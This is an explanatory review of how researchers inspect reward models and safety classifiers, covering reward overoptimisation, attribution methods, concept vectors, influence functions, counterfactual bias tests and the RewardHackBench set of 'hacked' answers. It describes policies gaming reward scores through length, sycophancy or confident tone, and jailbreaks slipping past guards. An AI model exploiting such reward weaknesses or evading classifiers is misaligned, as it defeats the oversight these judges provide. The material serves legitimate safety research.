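# Inspecting reward models and safety classifiers instead of the models they judge

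## What reward models and safety classifiers do, and what can be read inside them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for answers that people are likely to prefer. A safety classifier takes a prompt or an answer and labels it as allowed or not allowed. Companies that build chatbots use reward models to train a language model and safety classifiers to filter its inputs and outputs. Both are judges, meaning models that score or classify another model's text. Researchers call the model that writes the answers the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

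Most judges are language models with a different output layer, so many of the tools researchers have built to examine language models also work on judges. Nadaf (2026), who presents *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting reward models, argues that a policy trained with a reward model picks up the reward model's wrong preferences and often amplifies them.

### One answer through the pipeline

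Suppose a policy in training is given a dog owner's question about how toxic a garden pesticide is, and it writes several answers. One lists the symptoms of poisoning and the dose at which they start. Another says pleasantly that there is little to worry about. The reward model gives the first 1.4 and the second 0.4 (the numbers are invented). A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make the first answer more probable and the second less. Over many prompts, the policy becomes more likely to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, doesn't change the weights. The policy writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

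*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe, in which this optimisation comes last. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on example answers, then fit a reward model to human judgements, and then train the policy against the reward model. The name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is slightly misleading, because in the last step the feedback reaches the policy only through the reward model.

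Once the policy is deployed, the reward model is normally no longer used, and safety classifiers check the text instead. An input guard checks the dog owner's question before it reaches the policy, and should let it through. An output guard checks the answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer becomes a synthesis route after several paragraphs. A classifier that sees only the question cannot catch this. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes guards as a supplement to RLHF, because they can block or flag text without changing the policy.

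### From a language model to a score

A language model has two parts, as *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) sets out. The backbone turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state. The unembedding matrix then turns the hidden state into a score for every token (word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary, and those scores determine what comes next. To build a reward model, developers keep the backbone and discard the matrix. In its place they put a layer with a single output, as OpenAI did for its InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). This layer is the reward head. For a prompt x and an answer y it computes

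r(x, y) = w · h + b

where h is the hidden state at the last token, w is a vector of the same length and b is a constant. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a public reward model with 8 billion parameters, w has 4,096 entries. Whatever the backbone has worked out about the answer affects the score only so far as it moves h along that one direction. Nadaf considers this an advantage for inspection: there is one number to explain instead of a distribution over some 50,000 tokens, and the architecture itself supplies the direction to look along.

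Some reward models are built differently. ArmoRM, also public, predicts 19 separate qualities and weights them according to the prompt. *RLBFF* (2025) describes models that answer a yes-or-no question about whether a response meets a stated principle, with the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No" as the reward. This reward still depends on a single direction in the hidden state h, because the subtraction leaves only the difference between two rows of the unembedding matrix, multiplied by h. The paper's generative variant writes out its reasoning before answering, which makes it about a hundred times slower and means that the hidden state behind the verdict depends on that reasoning.

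### What the scores mean

Reward models learn from comparisons. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, ties those choices to the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The two pesticide answers score 1.4 and 0.4, so the reward model predicts that annotators would choose the informative one about 73% of the time. Training minimises a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. The loss is 0.13 when the chosen answer scored 2 points higher than the other, which hardly changes the weights, and 2.13 when it scored 2 points lower, which changes them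 a good deal.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score changes no prediction, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. A score of 1.4 therefore means nothing by itself, and a 5 for a poem and a 3 for some tax advice do not show that the poem is better. In the reward head, the constant b cancels, so r(A) − r(B) equals w · (h_A − h_B). Explaining a preference means explaining how two hidden states differ along w, so an inspector does best to work with pairs of answers to the same prompt.

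### When a high score stops meaning a better answer

Reward hacking means getting a high score through features that do not make the answer better. Training a reward model on human comparisons allows this. If annotators pick longer answers because those contain more information, length also predicts their choices, and the loss does not distinguish length from information. A policy trained against the reward model can then raise its score by padding its answers.

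The classic measurement comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, play the part of the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and watched the gold score. It rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output has moved from where it started, they fitted the gold score with

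- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The first curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. α reflects how fast real quality improves early on, and β reflects how fast the proxy's faults reduce that gain. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then held at n = 60,000. In their experiments, a penalty on KL divergence, the usual safeguard, worked like stopping early and gave no extra quality at a given distance, though they caution that this result may depend on training settings.

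According to the paper's discussion, if a proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, the gold score would lag behind the proxy's but never fall. It did fall, so either the noise did not meet those conditions, or the proxies rewarded something that made answers worse once a policy was optimized far enough toward it. The curves cannot show what that was. They also measure the gap between two reward models, which is only a stand-in for the gap between a reward model and people's judgments.

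*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "over-optimisation" only for the part of the curve where true reward falls as proxy reward rises. It also notes that earlier work found the same rise and fall in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. These methods therefore still have the problem, but they lack a reward model in which to look for it.

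### Kinds of safety classifier

Safety classifiers vary more in design than reward models do, and the design determines what an inspector can examine. The design most similar to a reward model is a language model backbone with a classification head. HaloGuard 2.0, which has 0.8 billion parameters, is built this way. After each token the policy writes, it estimates the probability that the answer so far is unsafe, and it signals a stop when that probability reaches 0.975 on one token or 0.70 on two in a row. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard, a family of safety classifiers from the makers of the Qwen language models, has one head for the user's prompt and another that classifies each token of the response, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Many of the methods that work on a reward head should also work on these heads.

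Other guards keep the output vocabulary and write their verdict as text. The generative version of Qwen3Guard, which *SalamahBench* (2026) uses to test Arabic language models, writes a safety label (safe, unsafe or controversial), a category of harm and, for answers, whether the policy refused. A text-matching script then extracts the labels. Anyone with access to the weights can also measure how much more probability the model assigns to "unsafe" than to "safe" at the point where it writes the safety label.

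OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models read a written set of content rules at the time of use and reason about them before labelling content, so a company can change its rules without retraining the classifier. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. OpenAI also warns that the written reasoning, which an inspector might hope to use, can contain invented material, including language that departs from the rules the model is supposed to apply.

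A safety classifier can also be built into the policy instead of run as a separate model. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, on the internal activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The policy already computes those activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Existing designs trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, where a few harmful lines can have little effect on an average over thousands of tokens. Using the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average helped. The team passes uncertain cases to a full language model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that probes resisted a fixed collection of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safeguards) about as well as separate fine-tuned classifiers did. Because a probe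 uses the policy's own activations, inspecting the classifier is hard to separate from inspecting the policy.

Except for guards that take their rules as input at run time, these classifiers learn their standards from labelled examples, and the labels often come from other models. Choi and colleagues had three commercial language models assign each text to one of 13 harm categories or a harmless category, and kept only the texts for which at least two models chose the same category. Training on labelled examples can teach a classifier a shortcut, which is a feature that correlates with the right label in the training data but isn't what the label is meant to capture. For example, about 98% of the unsafe answers in Lenin and colleagues' first corpus were unsafe from the first token, and the resulting guard judged the prompt and made little use of the answer. On pairs made up of a safe and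 an unsafe answer to the same prompt, it got only 13.9% of the pairs right.

### What there is to read inside

Nearly all these models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes two additions per layer. One comes from attention, which moves information between tokens, and the other from a small network called an MLP, which transforms the information at a single token. The final vector is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added. Since the reward head is linear, the score is also a sum, with one term for each component. Nadaf cautions that a component's term is not how much the score would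 change if the component were removed, because later layers compute their results from what earlier ones add.

Researchers often interpret these vectors in terms of directions. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept such as politeness corresponds to a direction in activation space. Projecting the residual stream onto that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of the direction shifts the model's behaviour accordingly. Barez and colleagues find support for this hypothesis for some concepts, but substantial evidence that it does not describe all of them. A reward model has at least one direction whose role is already known, the reward head.

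Probes, which serve as guards in Gemini, began as a research tool for finding directions. A researcher collects texts with and without some property, records the activations at one layer and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. If the classifier works on new texts, a weighted sum of that layer's activations can detect the property. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) shows that this works for toxicity from the early layers of two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, while sentiment and truthfulness were harder to detect in the smaller Llama model. A successful probe does not prove that the model uses the information. A reward model might represent the length of an answer but give it no weight in the score, and testing this requires changing the activations and checking whether the score changes.

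A probe also finds only what somebody thought to label. Sparse autoencoders need no labels. They start from the observation that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions and lets their directions overlap, an idea known as superposition. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Its encoder might turn a vector h of 4,096 numbers into a list z of 32,768, nearly all of them zero, from which its decoder rebuilds an approximation of h. Training minimises

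‖h − decoder(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity across many entries. Researchers then read the texts that activate an entry, or feature, and give it a name. The names are human guesses, and Barez and colleagues list features that duplicate one another, features that never activate and features that change with the random seed among the method's known troubles.

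A researcher who has a judge's weights can do more than measure how often it agrees with people. They can study what in an answer affects the judge's score, and whether its builders meant to reward that. They can also check whether the judge's internals look different when a policy is gaming the score than when the answer is good. Since one judge can shape many policies, they can also test whether looking for problems in the judge takes less work than looking for them in the policies.

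## Which methods built for classifiers carry over

Much of the earlier work on explaining image and text classifiers carries over to judges with a scoring head, because they also take a fixed input and return one output in a single forward pass. An inspector can therefore ask which words, concept or training example led to that output. This is harder to ask of a policy, whose answer comes from hundreds of random choices, each depending on the ones before it, or of a judge that writes out its reasoning first.

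### Where a judge differs from an ordinary classifier

A reward has no fixed zero, unlike a spam filter's probability. Training leaves a constant free for each prompt, and that constant can depend on the prompt's words in any way. Two reward models can therefore agree on every comparison and still give different weights to those words. Explanations based on the answer's words don't have this problem. To study the prompt's words, an inspector should explain the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt.

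The true label is also open to dispute, so when a reward model disagrees with a label, the label may be wrong. Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, ran two public safety classifiers, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, on 8,057 multi-turn jailbreak conversations. Llama Guard flagged 926 and ShieldGemma 1,029, but both flagged only 255 of the same conversations. Preference data has a similar problem. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that the Skywork reward model matched about 64% of people's choices in one large dataset. Refitting a single shared direction raised this to about 67%, and adding a personal correction for each annotator brought no further gain. The method did recover personal preferences that the team had planted in a second dataset, so it can find strong preferences but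 may have missed weaker ones.

Inputs to reward models and safety classifiers are long, so any method that rescores the text once per word takes a lot of compute. Somebody is also usually optimizing against the score, which makes rare errors matter more. An error that affects one text in 10,000 may be tolerable in an ordinary classifier, but not in a reward model. If one answer in 10,000 gets an undeserved top score, best-of-n sampling with n = 60,000, the largest n in Gao and colleagues' experiments, will include at least one such answer more than 99% of the time. Averages over a test set barely reflect errors this rare, so adversarial training and certification are useful alongside the methods below.

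### Input attribution

The plainest way to find out how much a word matters is to take it out and score the text again. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, define the attribution of token i as

I_i = r(E) − r(E with e_i replaced by e_∅)

where E is the list of embeddings (the vectors that stand for the tokens at the model's input), e_i is the embedding of token i and e_∅ is that of a neutral token. A text of N tokens needs N extra forward passes. A first-order approximation gets all N values from one forward and one backward pass:

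I_i ≈ ∇r · (e_i − e_∅)

where the gradient ∇r is taken with respect to e_i. Wu and colleagues applied this to process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. They used the attributions to divide each step's reward among its tokens, then trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on the result. It averaged 53.8% on seven benchmarks, against 50.6% when every token in a step got the same reward.

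The result depended heavily on the choice of neutral token. The padding token gave the 53.8% accuracy, but the token that marks the end of a chat turn gave only 50.3%, so the attributions brought no benefit. Wu and colleagues suggest that the end-of-turn token signals a finished response, which is part of what the reward model evaluates, so inserting it adds evidence instead of removing it. Their test is indirect, since it measures how well a policy learns rather than how well the formula predicts the effect of actually removing a token. They also used only the size of each attribution, because keeping the sign lowered accuracy to 52.6%, but an inspector needs the sign to tell whether a token raised or lowered the reward.

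A gradient describes a tiny step, and swapping a word is a large one. If the score has already levelled off, the gradient can be near zero for a word that matters. Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the real input x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The attributions then add up to F(x) − F(x′), the total difference from the baseline. *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) applies the formula to refusals to find the words that trigger them, and divides each word's value by its frequency in English to move common words down the list. This makes the lists easier to read, but it would also hide a judge's reaction to words as common as "sorry" or "the".

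Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The pesticide answer that scored 1.4 might have one sentence on symptoms and one on dose. Using invented numbers again, say the score is 0.2 with neither sentence, 1.0 with symptoms alone, and 0.4 with dose alone. Adding the symptoms sentence first raises the score by 0.8, and adding it second raises it by 1.0, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.9. The dose sentence gets 0.3. Together they account for the full rise of 1.2, from 0.2 to 1.4. If two sentences make the same point, removing either one alone may not change the score, but Shapley values split the credit between them.

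The number of subsets grows quickly with the length of the text, and 20 sentences already have about a million. *SCAR* (2025) therefore groups tokens into phrases, and *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses Owen values, a relative of Shapley values that needs less computation, growing with the square of the text's length. *ShapE-GRPO* (2026) points out that the theory treats a team as an unordered set, whereas reordering words changes what a text means. Masking words in place keeps the order, but it leaves fragments unlike anything in the judge's training data. The survey *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) lists such unnatural inputs as a general weakness of perturbation methods.

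Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, tested two standard explanation tools on a 304-million-parameter prompt-safety classifier. SHAP estimates Shapley values, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on copies of the text with words left out. On the AEGIS2.0 dataset, SHAP's word choices matched the reference labels with an F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) of 45.9, and LIME's with 31.7. A model that Islam and Surdeanu trained to classify the prompt and mark the relevant words at the same time scored 79.6.

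I am cautious about that comparison because the reference labels came from GPT-4o-mini, which listed the words that made a prompt look safe or unsafe. A high score means that the marked words look right. If the classifier relied on a shortcut, an attribution that exposed it would score lower. Islam and Surdeanu's masking test is more informative. Hiding the three words their model marked most confidently cut its F1 on unsafe prompts from 87.8 to 37.8.

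Subramanian and colleagues ran a removal test with controls, deleting up to 15% of the user's words from conversations that a guard had flagged and counting how often the verdict changed to safe. Deleting words from a list of suspicious-looking vocabulary changed 7.2% of Llama Guard's verdicts, while deleting random words changed 17.7%. So the words a reader would probably point to affected the verdict less than random words did. Deleting words chosen by a model trained to locate the relevant evidence changed 50.6% of Llama Guard's verdicts, but only 28.7% of ShieldGemma's.

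That model, MTAG-Probe, learned from replays in which Subramanian and colleagues swapped a passage for something neutral and checked whether the policy's later answers became safer. It doesn't use Llama Guard's internals, so its success shows that the deleted passages affect the guard's verdict but doesn't explain how the guard uses them. Most of its advantage came from picking the right message. When the verdict under test was MTAG-Probe's own, deleting random words within the messages it selected worked nearly as well as deleting the words it ranked highest (44.0% against 48.4%). Gradient methods ranked messages fairly well, with an average precision of 83.1 for gradient times input and 76.0 for integrated gradients, against 91.5 for MTAG-Probe. Prompting a language model to name the evidence was much less reliable. On conversations with no labelled evidence, the policy and a separate safety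 judge still named some more than 94% of the time.

### Concept vectors

Often a word is the wrong unit. Flattery can run through an answer without any one word carrying it. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method first developed for images, asks about the concept directly. The inspector trains a linear probe on the activations f(x) at some layer to tell texts that show the concept from texts that don't. The vector v perpendicular to the probe's boundary is the concept vector. The sensitivity of the output h to the concept, for input x, is the derivative along v:

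S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, applied this to three public classifiers of abusive language. Their concept was the description of a protected group in negative emotional terms, which often accompanies abuse but also occurs in non-abusive sentences such as "You have to stop calling them disgusting". They computed the share of 2,000 tweets for which S was positive, and the average size of the positive values. The share was 100% for both Jigsaw and TweetEval, but the average size differed. For TweetEval it was 0.15, compared with 0.01 for random concepts. For Jigsaw it was 0.04, no higher than for random concepts on that classifier.

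Results on 280 test sentences, half of them hateful and all containing the concept, supported this. TweetEval was the worst of the three classifiers at telling the hateful sentences from the others. Nejadgholi and colleagues warn that the scores are good only for comparing classifiers, and that a model may still have problems even if the method finds none. Results from three classifiers are also limited evidence that the method is reliable.

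A reward model's head is linear, so if v lives in the last hidden state, the derivative is w · v for every text. The derivative can depend on the text only at earlier layers. Nadaf measured six concepts on the Skywork model and found cosines with w between 0.245 (hedging) and 0.340 (agreement). Adding each vector to the residual stream raised the reward linearly, by 0.71 to 1.00 per unit. Each slope is about 2.9 times the corresponding cosine. A linear head would produce this constant ratio if the vectors were added close to it, so the slopes may add little evidence beyond the cosines. On ArmoRM the effects were about a hundredth as large.

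These vectors may not represent the traits they are named after. The confidence and hedging vectors both raised Skywork's reward, even though the two traits are near opposites. In Nadaf's paired comparisons, which included only two pairs for each trait, the same model penalised confident and sycophantic answers.

Eldagla and colleagues found that concept vectors can depend on which model wrote the example texts. They had two language models write examples for six concepts from identical prompts, then computed the concept vectors on the Skywork model. The average cosine between the two versions of a concept was 0.667. For repetition it was −0.248, so a conclusion about whether the reward model favours repetition could reverse depending on the writer. Vectors from two halves of the same writer's texts agreed at about 0.95, so random error doesn't explain the difference. The vectors for "safety"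 and "values" had a cosine of 0.98, so they are effectively the same concept. Eldagla and colleagues recommend reporting which model wrote the examples, or averaging over several models.

### Influence functions

Attribution and concept vectors describe what a judge responds to. Influence functions trace the response back to training data. Suppose one comparison d_i counted slightly more during training. The weights θ would settle somewhere slightly different, and so would anything computed from them, such as the loss L on a validation set. The influence of d_i is the rate of that change:

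influence(d_i) = −∇L(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(d_i; θ)

Here ℓ is the loss on one comparison and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive influence means that more weight on d_i would increase the validation loss L. Deleting one of n comparisons and retraining should change L by about −1/n times that comparison's influence, so the formula can estimate the change without retraining. To learn why the model prefers answer A to answer B, an inspector can replace L with r(A) − r(B).

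For the Bradley–Terry loss, the last factor is

∇ℓ = −(1 − p) · ∇[r(chosen) − r(rejected)]

where p is the probability the reward model gives to the annotator's choice. Comparisons that the model already predicts with confidence have almost no influence.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) made this practical for a reward model built on Llama-3-8B in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. They trained only a small add-on to the network, but even that has 42 million parameters, so H would have more than 10¹⁵ entries. They approximated the inverse of H using only dot products between gradients, and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. The computation took about 11 hours for 100,000 comparisons on their hardware.

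To test it, they took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers. They then ranked the comparisons by their influence on a validation set in which the better answer was also concise. A flipped comparison ranked above an unflipped one 80% of the time (an AUC of 0.80, where chance is 0.5). For labels flipped to favour sycophancy, the figure was 71%. Detectors based on the reward model's own uncertainty, or on distance from the validation examples, scored about 60%, so influence reflects more than how surprising a label is. In the original data, human annotators judged 47 of the 100 comparisons ranked most harmful to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random ones.

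The method finds only problems that the validation set covers. Fifty validation examples were enough, but the AUC dropped to 0.62 when Min and colleagues took them from a different dataset. The method also has weaker support in theory than in experiments. Its formula assumes a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, which language models do not have, and Lee and colleagues describe the method's effectiveness as debated for that reason. Nobody can compute exact influences at this scale to check the estimates. When Min and colleagues flipped the labels of harmful comparisons and retrained, accuracy rose on the concise and less sycophantic validation sets. They had used the same sets to choose the comparisons, so fresh data would have made a stronger test.

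### Choosing a method

Access usually determines which method to use. Someone who can only query a judge can still test it by deleting or rewriting text. Gradients and concept vectors require the weights. Influence functions require both the weights and the training comparisons, and companies seldom publish those comparisons. The table also lists methods that later sections explain.

| Method | Question | Access | Evidence |
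|---|---|---|---|
| Removing or masking text | Which passages does this score depend on? | Scores | Causal, for inputs that may be unnatural |
| Shapley values | How much does each part contribute? | Scores, many queries | Causal, averaged over unnatural inputs |
| Gradients, integrated gradients | Which tokens is the score sensitive to? | Gradients | Estimate of a causal effect; check by removal |
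| Concept vectors | Does moving towards a concept raise the score? | Weights, example texts | Causal for the direction, correlational for the concept's name |
| Influence functions | Which training comparisons moved this score? | Weights, training data | Estimate of a causal effect; check by retraining |
| Counterfactual rewriting | Does changing one attribute change the score? | Scores | Causal, if nothing else changed |
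| Automated search for biases | Which untested features go with high scores? | Scores | Correlational until rewriting confirms it |
| Probes | Do the activations contain this property? | Weights, labelled texts | Correlational |
| Component attribution | Which layers add to the score? | Weights | Correlational |
| Activation patching | Which layers does the score depend on? | Weights | Causal |
| Sparse autoencoders | Which features make up the score? | Weights, sample texts | Correlational until someone alters the features |
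| Certification | Can any edit of a given kind flip the verdict? | Usually weights | Proof, for that kind of edit only |

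## Testing a reward model for a suspected bias

To test a reward model for a suspected bias, inspectors write pairs of answers that differ in one attribute, such as length, list formatting, a confident tone or agreement with the user, and check which answer the model scores higher. The main difficulties are making sure that nothing else differs and deciding whether the preference is a mistake.

### From matched pairs to an effect size

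Suppose an inspector suspects that a reward model favours a confident tone. They take 100 answers, write a confident and a plain version of each, and subtract the plain version's score from the confident one's. Say the differences average 0.4, with a standard deviation of 1.0 (invented numbers). Then

- standardised effect (Cohen's d): 0.4 / 1.0 = 0.4
- standard error of the mean: 1.0 / √100 = 0.1
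- 95% interval: 0.4 ± 1.96 × 0.1, or about 0.2 to 0.6
- predicted preference: sigmoid(0.4), or about 60%

The interval excludes zero, so the model favours the confident versions. The last line applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the average difference, which gives a 60% preference. That is modest for any one pair, but a policy in training can get the extra reward on every answer it writes.

With three pairs and the same mean and standard deviation, the standard error would be 0.58. After the usual correction for small samples, the 95% interval would run from about −2.1 to 2.9, which is too wide to show whether the model rewards or penalizes confidence. Nadaf's library includes ready-made pairs for length, confidence, formatting, sycophancy and repetition, and reports Cohen's d for each. Nadaf calls these small sets "diagnostic, not statistical" and recommends that users supply their own.

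Standardising matters because reward models use different scales. In Nadaf's tests on helpfulness, preferred and rejected answers differed by 6.4 points on average for Skywork and by 0.08 for ArmoRM, so a raw difference of 0.4 would be a sixteenth of Skywork's average gap but five times ArmoRM's. The conversion to a percentage also makes sense only for a model whose scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Researchers divide by different quantities, so a report should name the denominator. For example, if scores across unrelated answers have a standard deviation of 4, dividing by it turns the effect of 0.4 into 0.1.

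### Rewriting twice

Writing hundreds of pairs by hand is slow, so researchers usually ask a language model to produce counterfactual rewrites, which are copies of a text with one attribute changed and as little else as possible. The rewriter tends to change other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrated this with an attribute that should have no effect on the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite each one to start with a consonant. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite, but GPT-4o had also corrected the typos without being asked, so the two-point difference can't be attributed to the first letter alone.

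Their remedy is to rewrite the rewrite, changing the attribute back, and to leave the original out of the comparison. The second rewrite of that review started with a vowel again, had no typos, and scored −5.6. The difference between the two rewrites is zero, which is the right answer. Write Re(y, 1) for a rewrite of answer y that has the attribute and Re(y, 0) for one that lacks it. The effect for one answer is then

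- if y has the attribute: r(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(Re(y, 0))
- if y lacks it: r(Re(y, 1)) − r(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

and the average over all answers estimates the attribute's causal effect on the reward. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased under two conditions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their contribution to the reward must simply add to everything else. As the team put typos into a growing share of words, single rewrites reported an increasingly negative effect of starting with a vowel, while double rewriting stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

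On real reward models, the naive method of comparing the average scores of long and short answers found much larger effects of length than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. They also examined a model whose developers had tried to remove several biases, including length bias, from an earlier model called FsfairX. They estimated that the new model had improved less than the naive method implied, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

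Double rewriting cannot help when changing the attribute also changes something else that matters. One published sample lists what a degree in criminal justice is able to do for a student. Asked for negative sentiment, GPT-4o changed "able" to "unable". ArmoRM's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when the second rewrite restored the meaning. The method treats the whole drop as an effect of sentiment, although the answer had also stopped being useful. In another sample, the rewrite turned a neutral question about folding clothes into one about whether they should be "annoyingly the same size". An inspector needs to read many of the pairs before trusting the average.

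*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter check to a single pair of answers. It adds the suspected attribute to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, and counts the explanation as confirmed only if the first score rises and the second falls. If rewriting alone raises scores, the first test becomes easier to pass and the second harder, so requiring both gives some protection. GPT-4o proposed explanations for FsfairX's preferences after seeing both answers and which one had scored higher, but only 36% of its explanations passed both tests, with 46% passing the first and 44% the second.

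### When a preference is a bias

An effect above zero shows that the model responds to the attribute, but it doesn't establish a bias, because annotators sometimes choose the longer answer for good reason. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides the quality of an answer into desirability, which doesn't depend on length, and information mass, which usually grows with length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) likewise treats part of the correlation between reward and length as a response to real information. A test for bias therefore needs a judgement of quality from outside the model. Researchers either ask people to judge the same pairs or choose tasks on which they can hold quality constant.

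Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models' preferences with people's in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They used double rewriting to make pairs for five attributes (length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness) and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per attribute. They measured bias as the share of pairs on which the reward model's preference differs from that of the majority of people. This share was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for list structure, because people liked the lists too. An inspector who looked only at the scores might have reported the preference for lists as a bias. Across the five attributes, having more of the attribute correlated at +0.36 with the models' choices and at −0.12 with people's.

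With a hundred pairs, such a percentage is accurate only to within about ten points either way. People's judgements can also have the same confounds as the model's. In the original data of *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer of two texts was also the better one in 99.3% of comparisons. The team reversed the lengths and had 12 annotators repeat 300 of their judgements, but it cautions that this still cannot isolate length bias, because regenerating a text to a word count may change its quality.

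Quality is easiest to hold constant when answers are either right or wrong. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used school mathematics problems with three answers each: a correct one averaging 171 words, an incorrect one averaging 184, and a wordy version of the correct one averaging 477. A reward model without length bias should score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is short or wordy. None of the five models tested did. An older model based on DeBERTa was at chance when the correct answer was short but usually scored the wordy correct answer above the incorrect one. Several newer models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. A test that looked only for a preference for longer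 answers would have missed this bias against them.

Fein and colleagues tested hedging in the same way. They argue that a model that can do the task should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged incorrect one, and a plain incorrect one last. Instead, all five models preferred plain incorrect answers to hedged incorrect ones. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer reduced accuracy by 22.6% on average.

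Testing for a bias towards agreeing with the user takes more care, because a user's suggestion is reasonable evidence when the model can't identify the right answer on its own. Fein and colleagues therefore kept only questions that the reward model got right when the user made no suggestion. When the user then proposed a wrong answer, the models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases. The DeBERTa model favoured wrong suggestions (63%) about as often as right ones (60%).

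*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) samples, for each prompt, 64 answers that agree with the user's mistaken belief and 64 that correct it, then measures the share of prompts for which the agreeing answers score higher on average. These answers are closer than edited pairs to what a policy would write. But agreeing and correcting answers can also differ in length or tone, so the design partly shares the naive comparison's weakness.

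Most requests have no answer that a script can check. For these, *BiasReducer* (2026) prompts a language model to count flattery, overconfidence or wordiness only if it is "present and unwarranted" by the request. This is the right test, but it relies on a second model to judge quality, and that model may have the same biases as the reward model.

### RewardHackBench

An inspector who has no answer pairs can start with a public set. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) presents a repair method of the same name and releases RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 pairs. Each pair has a correct answer and a "hacked" one that is worse but may look as good. The hacked answers follow 13 patterns, such as citing invented court cases, leaving out part of a legal test, or removing caveats like "likely" and "generally".

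Two New York attorneys wrote or revised the questions and correct answers for 784 of the pairs, which cover law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each correct answer to introduce one fault while keeping its length and structure, and three law students reviewed the results. The faulty answers average 1.01 times the length of the correct ones, so length can explain little of the result on these pairs. The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, an existing test of instruction following, and Liu and colleagues give no length ratio for them.

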